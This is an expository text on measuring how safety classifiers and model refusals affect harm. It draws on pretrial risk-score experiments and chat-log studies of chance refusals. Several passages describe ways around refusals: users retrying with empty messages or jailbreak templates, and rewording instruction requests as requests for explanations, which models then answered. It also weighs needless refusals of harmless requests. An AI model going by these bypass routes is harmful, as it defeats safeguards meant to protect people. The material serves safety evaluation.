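Some classifiers only give a risk score to a human reviewer or another model, and that reviewer or model decides whether to refuse the request. The score is useful if it leads to more refusals of requests that would have led to harm, but it makes decisions worse if the extra refusals are of harmless requests. Courts face the same problem with the risk scores that some judges see when deciding whether to release an arrested person before trial.

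In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses criminal history and age to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime, and it comes with a recommendation that the judge can ignore. Court staff calculated the score for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even, which made the assignment effectively random. The judge then either released the person on a signature bond, a written promise to return, or required cash bail. The preliminary data cover 1,891 people, with one hearing each and a year of follow-up.

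Here are the counts for missed court dates:

| Decision and outcome | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, attended court | 487 | 484 |
| Signature bond, missed court | 218 | 221 |
| Cash bail, attended court | 180 | 182 |
| Cash bail, missed court | 58 | 61 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The judge demanded cash bail in 25.2 percent of cases without the score and 25.6 percent with it. The share of people who missed court was 29.3 percent without the score and 29.7 percent with it. On average, the score barely changed either rate, but these averages don't show whether it changed which people had to post cash bail.

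### Safe, preventable and risky cases

Imai and colleagues sorted people by how they would behave under each decision. In this section, therefore, Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes under each decision D, not under each condition Z. For missed court dates, Y(0) is whether the person would miss court if given a signature bond, and Y(1) is whether they would miss it if given cash bail.

| Stratum | Y(0) | Y(1) | Equivalent stratum for a safeguard |
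|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | Never harmful |
| Preventable | 1 | 0 | Prevented |
| Risky | 1 | 1 | Always harmful |

The monotonicity assumption rules out the fourth group, people who would attend court on a signature bond but miss it on cash bail. Imai and colleagues find this reasonable because custody makes it hard to skip court or commit a crime. They concede that the assumption could fail if paying bail left someone short of money and led them to commit a crime.

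The method also assumes that the score affects behaviour only through the judge's decision (an exclusion restriction). This is plausible because an arrested person may not know whether the judge saw a score. Finally, the method assumes no interference between cases. A test for influence from earlier hearings found no evidence of any (p = 0.71), but it could reliably detect only large effects. If the judge learned from the scores and applied the lessons to cases without them, the experiment would understate the score's effect.

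Under these assumptions, anyone who received a signature bond and attended court was safe, and anyone who missed court despite cash bail was risky. Randomisation gives the two halves of the experiment the same mix of strata, apart from chance. If fewer safe people received signature bonds when the judge had the score, more of them must have received cash bail. The counts above give these changes, in percentage points of all cases:

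| Stratum | Change in cash bail | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +0.6 | −3.9 to +5.1 |
| Preventable | −0.5 | −4.6 to +3.6 |
| Risky | +0.3 | −1.9 to +2.5 |

A helpful score would have lowered the first number and raised the second. Instead, the first rose slightly and the second fell slightly, but the intervals are far too wide to tell whether the score helped or hurt.

### How large is each group?

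Dividing each change by the size of its stratum gives the effect within that stratum, but the sizes are harder to estimate. If we assume only randomisation, the exclusion restriction and monotonicity, the counts are consistent with a safe share of 52 to 70 percent, a risky share of 6 to 29 percent and a preventable share of 0.5 to 42 percent, even before allowing for sampling error.

To get single values, Imai and colleagues add unconfoundedness and overlap, here for the judge's decision instead of the score. The shares among people with the same recorded features x then follow:

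- Safe people are exactly those with Y(0) = 0, because monotonicity rules out a missed date on bail for anyone who would attend without it. People on signature bonds reveal Y(0), so the safe share is P(Y = 0 | D = 0, x).
- Risky people are exactly those with Y(1) = 1, and people on cash bail reveal Y(1), so the risky share is P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x).
- The preventable share is the remainder, which equals P(Y = 1 | D = 0, x) − P(Y = 1 | D = 1, x).

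Imai and colleagues divided decisions into three levels: a signature bond, cash bail up to 1,000 dollars, and higher bail. They estimated that 67 percent of people were safe, 6 percent would attend court if given at least the smaller bail, 7 percent would attend only with the larger bail, and 20 percent would miss court regardless.

The raw counts show why the recorded features matter. People missed court in 31.1 percent of cases with a signature bond and 33.2 percent with the smaller bail. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives −2.1 percent as the share of people for whom the smaller bail is just enough, but a share cannot be negative. Judges may have given bail to people who were already more likely to miss court, although the gap could also be chance. Imai and colleagues note that negative shares would be evidence against their assumptions. But their main statistical model forces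 every share to be positive, so its estimate of 6 percent is not evidence that the assumptions hold.

Unconfoundedness is doubtful here because the data omit the police affidavit, which the judge always read, and what the judge sometimes heard about the person's job and family. Imai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a correlation ρ between the unrecorded influences on the decision and those on the person's behaviour, where ρ = 0 corresponds to unconfoundedness. The results were broadly similar at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3, though very uncertain for women. Because the data lack information as rich as an affidavit, a correlation above 0.3 seems possible.

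### What the score changed

Imai and colleagues found little overall effect within any stratum for missed court dates or new crimes. The score may have made the judge more lenient towards women in every stratum, and harsher towards men in the preventable and risky strata for violent crime. If the leniency towards women is real, the score did not help the judge tell safe women from risky ones. These results rest on only 400 women and 109 new violent crimes, and the researchers call them suggestive.

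The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the score modestly changed decisions. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. Outcomes differed little, and new crimes occurred in 28 percent of cases with the score and 27 percent without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

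Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may predict behaviour poorly, since people with different scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail may also have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If this is right, even a perfect score could have prevented misconduct only among that 5 percent. A company should likewise estimate how much harm refusals can prevent before paying for a better classifier.

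The Dane County result is consistent with other findings. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on AI in courts and concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The same experiment with a classifier

The design used in courts can easily be applied to safety classifiers. Suppose reviewers decide whether to refuse suspicious requests, and they see a classifier's score for a random half of the requests.

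| Symbol | Court | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Does the judge see the score? | Does the reviewer see the score? |
| D | Cash bail (1) or signature bond (0) | Refusal (1) or answer (0) |
| Y | Does the person miss court or commit a crime? | Does harm follow? |

Y must cover more than the immediate output for the risky group to be meaningful. It could record whether the user obtains dangerous instructions by the end of the day, including by rewording a refused request. Using only each user's first suspicious request would reduce interference, just as the court study used only one hearing per person.

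An invented log has two kinds of request, and reviewers decide at random within each kind:

| | Dangerous chemistry | Violent fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests | 30% | 70% |
| Harm after an answer | 50% | 5% |
| Harm after a refusal | 10% | 3% |
| Refused without the score | 40% | 10% |
| Refused with the score | 60% | 15% |

For chemistry, the safe share is 1 − 0.50 = 50 percent, the risky share is 10 percent, and the preventable share is the remaining 40 percent. For fiction, the safe, risky and preventable shares are 95, 3 and 2 percent.

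Out of 1,000 requests, the score adds 60 refusals in chemistry and 35 in fiction. Unconfoundedness implies that the extra refusals within each topic have the same mix of strata as the topic as a whole. Of the 60 in chemistry, 24 are therefore preventable, 30 safe and 6 risky. Adding the fiction requests gives:

| Stratum | Requests | Extra refusals | Rise in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 815 | 63 | 8 points |
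| Preventable | 134 | 25 | 18 points |
| Risky | 51 | 7 | 14 points |

The refusal rate rises more than twice as much in the preventable group as in the safe group. But the safe group is so large that two-thirds of the extra refusals are for requests that would have caused no harm, so an operator should consider both figures.

Whether those refusals are worthwhile depends on how bad a preventable harm is compared with a needless refusal. A refusal makes no difference to risky requests, so for a yes-or-no decision, Imai and colleagues' rule reduces to comparing the preventable and safe shares. If one preventable harm is as bad as *k* needless refusals, the reviewer should refuse when *k* times the preventable share exceeds the safe share. That requires *k* to be above 1.25 for chemistry and above 47.5 for fiction. In the court data, the same kind of calculation favoured signature bonds for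 the vast majority of people unless misconduct was counted as much worse than needless bail.

The exclusion restriction needs more care with a classifier than in court. It fails if the model that writes the answer also receives the score, because the model may then write a more guarded answer without refusing, so only the reviewer should see the score.

Unconfoundedness fails if reviewers read the whole prompt but the log keeps only the topic. Reviewers would then refuse the worst chemistry requests and answer the milder ones, so the harm observed after answers would understate how dangerous the topic is. The company should calculate the classifier's score for every request, including those where the reviewer doesn't see it, and include it among the recorded features, as Imai and colleagues did with the court's recommendation. A fully automatic rule can have all its inputs in the log, but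 if it always makes the same decision for the same inputs, there is no overlap.

### When a refusal is always harmless

If Y records only whether the output is harmful, and every refusal is a harmless fixed message, then Y(1) = 0 for all requests. Imai and colleagues call this strong monotonicity. They consider it plausible for missed court dates but not for new crimes, because some people in their data committed crimes while in custody.

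Under strong monotonicity, the risky group is empty, so a request is preventable if answering it would cause harm and safe otherwise. Its group therefore depends only on Y(0), the outcome if the request is answered. The log records Y(0) only for answered requests. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem because the decision-maker's choice of which requests to answer determines which outcomes are known. If reviewers had good reasons for their refusals, the harm rate among answered requests is a poor guide to the rate among refused ones.

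A randomised score gets around part of this problem. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that it reveals how the number of mistaken refusals changes, even though nobody can see which refusals are mistaken. Suppose each half of an experiment has 1,000 requests:

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, harmless | 800 | 780 |
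| Answered, harmful | 60 | 30 |
| Refused | 140 | 190 |

Because the split is random, apart from chance, both halves contain the same number of requests that would be harmless if answered. Reviewers with the score answered 20 fewer of these, so they must have refused 20 more. They also gave 30 fewer harmful answers. On balance, 30 of the 50 extra refusals stopped a harmful answer and 20 did not. The score is worth using if a needless refusal is less than 1.5 times as bad as a harmful answer.

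This calculation requires neither unconfoundedness nor a model of the requests. However, it describes only the change, so any number of the original 140 refusals, from none to all, could have been mistakes.

When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method in Dane County, they found that the score did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The experiment did not test what would happen if the court followed the score's recommendations automatically, so they could only calculate bounds on the result, but the bounds were narrow enough to be useful. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the recommendations alone were wrong significantly more often than the judge, mainly because the score recommended bail for people who would not have missed court or committed such a crime. A large language model's decisions were also worse than the judge's. A company could use the same bounds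 to check whether a classifier is ready to replace its reviewers.

### Learning from reviewers who disagree

Without a randomised score, differences between decision-makers can help fill in missing outcomes. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, use the fact that a case one judge refuses might have gone to a more lenient judge. If the court assigns cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix, so the lenient judge's cases include outcomes that are missing from the strict judge's.

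Suppose two reviewers receive requests at random. Of the requests assigned to the strict reviewer, 70 percent get an answer and 3 percent get a harmful answer. For the lenient reviewer, the figures are 90 percent and 9 percent. If the lenient reviewer would answer every request the strict one would, then the two disagree on 20 percent of requests, and answering those adds 6 percentage points of harmful answers. Therefore, 30 percent of the answers to those requests are harmful.

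The outcomes for the remaining 10 percent, which both reviewers refuse, are still unknown. The harm rate with no refusals would be 9 percent if none of them led to a harmful answer and 19 percent if all of them did.

Chen and colleagues give a condition under which this range shrinks to one value. Roughly, among requests with the same recorded features, those on which reviewers disagree must be just as harmful as the rest. In the example, the condition implies a harm rate of 30 percent with no refusals, but that rate can't exceed 19 percent given the lenient reviewer's data. The condition therefore fails here, as it will whenever reviewers agree about the obviously harmless requests and disagree about borderline ones. Chen and colleagues call the assumptions behind exact answers too strong and recommend bounds when those assumptions fail.

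They also describe earlier work that treats a case as bad if several decision-makers consistently reject it. For a safety filter, the operator would have to assume that every consistently blocked request is harmful, when the goal was to find out whether it is.

An automated system may have no reviewers to disagree, but its operator could vary the filter's threshold at random, for example by assigning each request a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.8. This is better than using two reviewers because any request that passes the strict cutoff must also pass the lenient one. Randomly assigning requests to different guard models would also work, although each model might block requests that another allows. A gradual rollout by country would not work, because requests differ between countries. In every case, the operator learns nothing about requests that all versions refuse, which are probably the most dangerous.

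### Principal scores

The strata so far describe how harm depends on the decision. Statisticians more often define principal strata by how the decision depends on the treatment. For a classifier's score, these strata are:

| Stratum | Refused without the score? | Refused with the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Always refused | Yes | Yes |
| Newly refused | No | Yes |
| Newly answered | Yes | No |
| Always answered | No | No |

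The operator can estimate how much harm the score prevents among newly refused requests if no requests are newly answered and the exclusion restriction holds. All of the score's effect on harm then comes from the newly refused requests, so the average effect per newly refused request is the fall in harm divided by the rise in refusals. In the chemistry and fiction example, this is 25 ÷ 95, or about 26 percent.

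If the answering model sees the score, the exclusion restriction fails and so does this calculation. Ding and Lu (2016), in *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores*, offer an alternative. A principal score is the probability that a request belongs to a given stratum, based on its recorded features. Let r0 and r1 be the refusal rates without and with the classifier's score among requests with the same features. If the newly answered group is empty, the principal scores are:

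- always refused: r0
- newly refused: r1 − r0
- always answered: 1 − r1.

We can't tell from these probabilities which answered requests would have been newly refused. Ding and Lu therefore assume principal ignorability. This means that among requests that share the same features and that reviewers answer without the score, those that the score would have turned into refusals are as likely to lead to harm as the rest. Ding and Lu make a similar assumption about requests that reviewers refuse with the score.

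The analyst can then weight each topic by its number of newly refused requests, which in the example is 60 for chemistry and 35 for fiction. With these weights, harm averages 33 percent after an answer and 7 percent after a refusal. The difference is again 26 percentage points because the invented data satisfy both sets of assumptions.

Principal ignorability is a strange assumption to make about a classifier, because a good classifier should lead reviewers to refuse the more harmful requests within each topic. The assumption rules this out unless the features include whatever guides the classifier. Including the classifier's score among the features again helps, because we then compare requests that it rated equally dangerous. Ding and Lu argue that researchers should always test how much the results of such analyses depend on ignorability and monotonicity.

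### When a score also leads to answers

Monotonicity in these strata means that the newly answered group is empty. In Imai and colleagues' study, by contrast, monotonicity concerned the effect of decisions on behaviour, and the score could move decisions in either direction. The newly answered group must be empty if the classifier can only add refusals to those reviewers have already made. It is unlikely to be empty if reviewers see the score first, because a low score may persuade them to answer a request they would otherwise have refused. In Dane County, decisions moved towards the recommendations, some of which were for leniency.

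Tong, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric principal stratification analysis beyond monotonicity*, replace this assumption with an odds ratio θ:

θ = (always refused × always answered) ÷ (newly refused × newly answered).

When θ is 5, the odds that reviewers refuse with the score are five times as high for requests they would refuse without it as for requests they would answer without it. When θ is 1, the decisions with and without the score are independent among requests with the same features. When θ is infinite, either the newly refused or the newly answered group is empty. If the score also raises the refusal rate, the newly answered group must be the empty one.

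The data can't determine θ, but once the analyst picks a value, the always refused share is

[1 + (θ − 1)(r0 + r1) − √δ] ÷ [2(θ − 1)],

where δ = [1 + (θ − 1)(r0 + r1)]² − 4θ(θ − 1)r0r1. When θ is exactly 1, the share is simply r0 × r1. The other three shares follow from the refusal rates. For the chemistry requests, where the score raises refusals from 40 to 60 percent:

| θ | Always refused | Newly refused | Newly answered | Always answered |
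|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 36% | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 32.4% | 27.6% | 7.6% | 32.4% |
| 20 | 37% | 23% | 3% | 37% |
| Infinite | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

The refusal rate rises by 20 percentage points in every row, but the share of requests whose outcome changes varies from 20 to 52 percent. Assuming principal ignorability, the analyst can use these shares to calculate the effect on harm in each stratum and report how it changes with θ.

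Wu and colleagues' correlation, which earlier gave a range of values for the weak filter, serves a similar purpose. But the possible correlations depend on the two rates, so a value that makes sense for one topic may be impossible for another. The odds ratio can take any value from zero to infinity whatever the rates are, so an analyst can use the same θ for every topic. In a limited simulation, Tong and colleagues found that doing so caused only mild bias when the true value varied.

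The simulations also suggest that it is safer to allow for violations of monotonicity than to assume it holds. Assuming monotonicity when it did not hold often biased the results, while analyses that allowed for violations could still give approximately valid results when there were none.

The same formula works for the strata of harmful outputs, with harm rates in place of refusal rates. With an odds ratio of 20, a prompt's two outcomes still usually agree, but the weak filter from earlier prevents harm on 10.8 percent of prompts and induces it on 5.8 percent. Under monotonicity, it prevents harm on 5 percent and induces it on none.

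## Chance refusals in public chat logs

In Dane County, whether a case came with a score depended on whether its case number was odd or even. A language model's refusals can vary by chance without such a rule, because the model samples its responses and can refuse a prompt in one conversation but answer the identical prompt in another. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) used these chance refusals to estimate how a refusal affects the user. The treatment is a refusal, so it corresponds to D, not Z. The outcome is whether the user continues the conversation, and the study does not measure harm.

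For each conversation, D is 1 if the model's first response was a refusal, and Y is 1 if the user then sent another message. Y(1) and Y(0) indicate whether the user would continue after a refusal and after an answer, respectively. Kireyev designed the method for companies that build products on another firm's model. These companies have logs and worry that refusals drive users away, but can't switch refusals off for an experiment.

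The data come from two public collections: LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains conversations from a demo site where visitors in 2023 chose among many models, and WildChat, which contains conversations from a free chatbot that ran OpenAI's models. Kireyev kept English conversations whose first message scored above 0.01 on OpenAI's moderation tool, which excluded plainly benign prompts. The study covers 15 models, four of which appear in two samples, for a total of 19 model-and-dataset pairs.

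Most refusals don't happen by chance. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent each of 876 harmful prompts five times to each of four small open models, at the same sampling temperature that WildChat used. For 13 to 24 percent of prompts, depending on the model, the five responses were a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers. For the rest, all five responses were of the same kind. A comparison of all refused conversations with all answered ones would therefore mostly compare different kinds of prompt.

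### Matching and weighting

The matching method pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that began similarly. The crudest version in the study requires only that the two have similar moderation scores. It paired a request for code to destroy the world with an exam question about a facial nerve because both scored about 0.012.

A stricter version also compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (1,024 of them here) that summarises a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In one of the resulting pairs, both conversations began with the same request for a violent gangster's speech. The user left after the model Vicuna-13b refused in one conversation, but continued after it answered in the other. Good matches are scarce. Vicuna-13b refused 537 prompts in the sample, but the stricter version found only 61 pairs.

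Weighting uses the whole sample. Each answered conversation gets the weight e/(1 − e), where the propensity score *e* is the probability that the model refuses a prompt with the same features. An answered prompt with a propensity of 0.8 counts four times because it resembles the prompts the model refused, while one with a propensity of 0.1 counts for only a ninth. After weighting, the answered conversations should have the same mix of features as the refused ones.

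Kireyev's main method, augmented inverse-propensity weighting, adds a prediction m0 of how likely the user is to continue after an answer. The effect on refused conversations is

[sum over refused of (Y − m0) − sum over answered of (Y − m0) × e/(1 − e)] ÷ number refused.

The first sum compares what users did after a refusal with what the model of user behaviour predicts they would have done after an answer. The second sum corrects that prediction using conversations where users got an answer. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right result if either the propensity scores or the predictions are right. The propensity scores and predictions both depend on the same recorded features, so the method can't correct for a relevant feature that wasn't recorded.

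### One conversation by hand

One user asked GPT-4-Turbo for an invented episode of *Encanto* in which a character hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The identical prompt appears in ten conversations, and the model refused nine times and answered once. Kireyev works through the calculation with one of the refusals and the single answer. Refusals make up 16.32 percent of the 36,410 conversations in this sample.

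| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity e | 0.559 | 0.497 |
| Predicted chance of continuing, m0 | 0.293 | 0.371 |
| Did the user continue? | No | No |
| Y − m0 | −0.293 | −0.371 |
| Multiplier | 1 | −0.497/0.503 = −0.988 |
| Contribution (product ÷ 0.1632) | about −1.8 | about +2.2 |

The refused conversation lowers the estimate because the user had a predicted 29 percent chance of continuing after an answer but left after the refusal. The answered conversation raises it because that user also left, which suggests that the predictions for such prompts are too high. The average of all 36,410 contributions is −0.1339, so a refusal by this model lowers the chance that the user continues by an estimated 13.4 percentage points.

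The two rows of predictions differ, even though the prompts are identical, because Kireyev splits the data into five parts and predicts each part with models trained on the other four. The propensities also look low for a prompt that the model refused nine times out of ten. If the true propensity is 0.9, the answered conversation should have a weight of 9 instead of about 1. In that case the estimate depends on accurate predictions of user behaviour.

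The paper contains an inconsistency about the formula. The main text names the effect on refused conversations as its target, but then prints

m1 − m0 + D(Y − m1)/e − (1 − D)(Y − m0)/(1 − e),

where m1 is the predicted chance of continuing after a refusal. This is the usual formula for the average effect over all conversations, including those the model answered. For the refused *Encanto* conversation it gives −0.32 instead of −1.8. The worked example in the appendix uses the refused-only formula, and Kireyev reports that rerunning the code this way reproduces the published −13.39 points exactly. The published results therefore appear to be effects on refused conversations, with a misprint in the main text. Some doubt remains, because another appendix still refers readers to the main-text formula and the worked example checks only one of the 19 pairs.

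### How refusals affected users

Thirteen of the 19 pairs met Kireyev's standards for a precise estimate, which include at least 500 refusals and a 95 percent interval no wider than 12 points. "Risky" marks a sample that Kireyev filled with prompts the moderation tool had flagged.

| Model | Dataset | Effect on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
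| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
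| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, without chat training | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The first seven reductions are statistically significant, and the other six effects are indistinguishable from zero.

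Adjustment changes the estimate most for Koala-13b. Its users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but the gap is 3 points after adjustment. According to Kireyev, this is because models refuse risky prompts more often, and people who send such prompts tend to leave early whatever the response.

The intervals are adjusted because many conversations come from the same user or repeat nearly the same prompt. Without this adjustment, the standard error for GPT-3.5-turbo would be 6.55 times smaller and the increase would look significant. However, Kireyev chose the 13 pairs using the narrower, unadjusted intervals, and four of the final intervals are wider than the 12-point limit.

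### When a model refuses too predictably

Overlap failed for Llama-2-13b-chat. The model refused 68 percent of the risky prompts, so 757 answered conversations had to represent 1,608 refused ones. Nearly half the prompts had a refusal propensity above 0.9. An answered prompt has a weight of 9 at a propensity of 0.9 and 49 at 0.98, so a few unusual conversations can dominate the result.

Kireyev's estimate for this model is −24.5 points, with an interval from −36.1 to −12.9. The unadjusted gap was about −16 points, so adjustment made the estimate larger, whereas it made the Koala estimate smaller. When Kireyev kept only prompts with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, the estimate shrank to −18.0. That figure is more trustworthy, but it excludes the prompts that the model almost always refuses. Kireyev left the pair out of the main results and noted that the models an operator most wants to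 audit may be the ones whose logs contain the least usable variation.

The problem is probably worse with newer models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) collected benchmark prompts that six production models had refused and sent each one four more times to the model that had refused it. Depending on the model, only 1.9 to 15.0 percent of these prompts got both refusals and other responses. Jordan left out the most harmful prompts, which matter most to an analyst of misuse.

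Chance refusals are also more common on some topics than others. When Larsen sampled 20 responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B at several temperatures, responses were unstable for 89 percent of copyright requests and for none of the 15 requests about self-harm. An operator who studies chance refusals could therefore learn a lot about requests for song lyrics but nothing about the most dangerous requests.

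### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Unconfoundedness can't be tested directly, but an analyst can calculate how large a violation would overturn a result. For matched pairs, the violation can be measured with Rosenbaum's Γ, the largest factor by which a hidden feature could multiply one prompt's odds of refusal relative to its match's. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, so both prompts in a pair were equally likely to be the refused one.

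Suppose there are 100 pairs in which exactly one user continued, and in 80 of them that user had received an answer. If refusals had no effect and Γ were 1, we would expect about 50. Even with no effect, a hidden feature that affects refusals and perfectly predicts who continues could raise the chance that the continuing user got the answer to as much as Γ/(1 + Γ) in each pair, or two-thirds when Γ is 2. In a one-sided test, a count of 80 stays significant at the 5 percent level until Γ reaches about 2.6.

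By convention, a result is strong if it survives a Γ of 3, meaning it could withstand a hidden confounder that tripled the odds of refusal. Six of Kireyev's 13 pairs meet this standard, and the original GPT-4 has the highest Γ, at 6.34. But three of the six meet it only when matched on moderation scores alone, and two of those, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, show no significant effect once the analysis includes the prompt's text. For GPT-4o-mini, matching on scores gave an effect of −13.1 points with a Γ of 4.94, but the full adjustment, which includes the text, gave only −1.0 points.

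A Γ of 3 may be a demanding test in medicine, where few unrecorded traits triple a patient's odds of treatment, but it is an easy one for language models, because small changes in wording can have large effects on refusals. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests for explanations of the same topics. The models tested had refused each original at least once in about four attempts, but they consistently answered 263 of the rewrites.

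### From continuing to later harm

To study misuse, an analyst would still compare refused and answered prompts but use harm as the outcome. This is nearly pointless for the immediate output, because under strong monotonicity the effect is just how often an answer would have been harmful. Rerunning the refused prompts until the model answers would measure that rate more directly.

The outcome Y should be whether any response in the conversation, including the first, is harmful. If Y covered only later responses, a conversation in which the user got dangerous instructions immediately and left would count as harmless, which could make refusals look worse than answers.

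Suppose 60 percent of answers to a set of prompts would be harmful. After a refusal, 28 percent of users try again and half of those get a harmful answer, so 14 percent of refused conversations still produce one. If answered conversations contain no further harm after the first answer, a refusal lowers the harm rate by 60 percentage points for the immediate output but by only 46 over the whole conversation.

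Monotonicity no longer holds by construction either. A user whose prompt would have received a harmless answer might respond to a refusal with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training) and get a harmful one. The earlier bounds give a prevented share of 46 to 60 percent and an induced share of 0 to 14 percent.

### What users do after a refusal

The 28 percent in this example comes from the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, the only one of the 13 where the estimate for refusals was clearly above zero, though not significantly so. Kireyev had a language model classify what users wrote after a refusal. Of these messages, 41 percent were empty, and 78 percent of the rest repeated or escalated the refused request. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check the model often produced what it had just refused.

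These percentages cover only users who continued. Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors implies that about 32 percent did, which gives these approximate numbers:

| What the user did next | Per 1,000 refused conversations |
|---|---|
| Left | 677 |
| Sent an empty message | 132 |
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 116 |
| Tried a jailbreak or other escalation | 33 |
| Did something else, such as complain or change the subject | 42 |

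The other samples had fewer retries. Across all 13 samples, the turn after the refusal was an empty message or another attempt in about 11 percent of refused conversations.

The 78 percent figure doesn't show that refusals cause people to repeat themselves. The corresponding share after an answer was higher, at 89 percent across the 13 samples, because the classifier counted ordinary refinements such as asking for a shorter version. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses different categories and reports that re-attempts make up about 43 percent of all follow-up messages in WildChat. Jailbreak attempts are better evidence of a reaction to refusals. They made up 17.3 percent of non-empty messages after a refusal by GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.6 percent after an answer. Empty messages rose from 1.3 percent after an answer to 41 percent after a refusal.

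A user can also retry by opening a new conversation, which this outcome would record as leaving. In the three largest WildChat samples, both conversations came from the same internet address in 77 to 84 percent of matched pairs. In one pair, the same jailbreak template was sent twice, and the refused conversation ended while the answered one continued. That user may have retried successfully, in which case the refusal prevented nothing. Analysts of misuse should therefore link conversations by user and follow them for a day or so, although a retry in a new chat also creates interference. WildChat's scrambled internet addresses make this linking possible, but LMSYS has no user identifiers.

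Retries probably work better after chance refusals than after consistent ones. If a model refuses a prompt 56 percent of the time, as the propensity suggests for the *Encanto* request, a user who tries three more times has an 83 percent chance of getting an answer. If it refuses 98 percent of the time, the chance is only 6 percent. A study of chance refusals would therefore tend to understate how much harm consistent refusals prevent.

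This calculation assumes that each retry is an independent draw. That holds in a new conversation but not in the same one, where the earlier refusal is part of the model's input. Jordan tested this with requests for a negative verdict on some type of institution. Claude Opus 5 complied 29 percent of the time when asked directly and 66 percent after refusing a more extreme version of the same request. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance fell from 25 to 2 percent. None of these requests was dangerous, and on refused benchmark prompts, most of which asked for something usable, no model became significantly more compliant. But the results suggest that the effect of a refusal on later harm could vary widely between models.

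### What the embedding can miss

An important strength of Kireyev's design is that it uses only the first message of each conversation, so the model has no other information about the user. A determined user may be more likely to cause harm later, but determination can't affect whether the model refuses that message unless it shows in the prompt or the user can change the model's settings. If the model refuses only one of two identical prompts under identical settings, the difference is due to chance.

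Confounding becomes a concern when prompts are similar but not identical. A confounder would have to influence the refusal, predict later harm and be poorly captured by the embedding or the moderation score. The kind of answer the user wants is a good candidate. A request for instructions and a request for an explanation may have similar embeddings because they share a topic, but Jordan's rewriting test shows that models treat them differently.

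Here is an invented example in which the two kinds of request are equally common and the recorded features can't tell them apart:

| | Instructions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of refusal | 80% | 10% |
| Harm by the end, after an answer | 70% | 4% |
| Harm by the end, after a refusal | 30% | 2% |

Refusals reduce harm for both kinds of prompt, but eight-ninths of the refused prompts ask for instructions, compared with two-elevenths of the answered ones. The harm rate is therefore 27 percent after a refusal and 16 percent after an answer, so refusals appear to raise harm by 11 points. In the refused conversations, they actually reduce it by 36 points. The hidden feature, whether a prompt asks for instructions, multiplies the odds of refusal by 36, far more than a Γ of 3 allows.

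The embedding could also miss the end of a long prompt. Kireyev used Mixedbread's *mxbai embed large v1*. On its page for the model, Mixedbread suggests a maximum of 512 tokens and warns that longer texts may be cut off. Many jailbreaks open with a long standard script and put the request last. Two prompts with the same script could therefore have the same embedding even if one ends with a request for a rude joke and the other with a request for malware. The moderation score might separate them, but it is a single number. Kireyev acknowledges that the embedding could miss jailbreak markers or features of style that the model responds to.

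Settings can also confound the comparison. Users of the LMSYS site could adjust the sampling temperature, but the log didn't record their choices. Someone determined to get forbidden content might raise the temperature and also keep trying after a refusal. WildChat is less exposed to this problem because it logged the settings and nearly everyone used the defaults.

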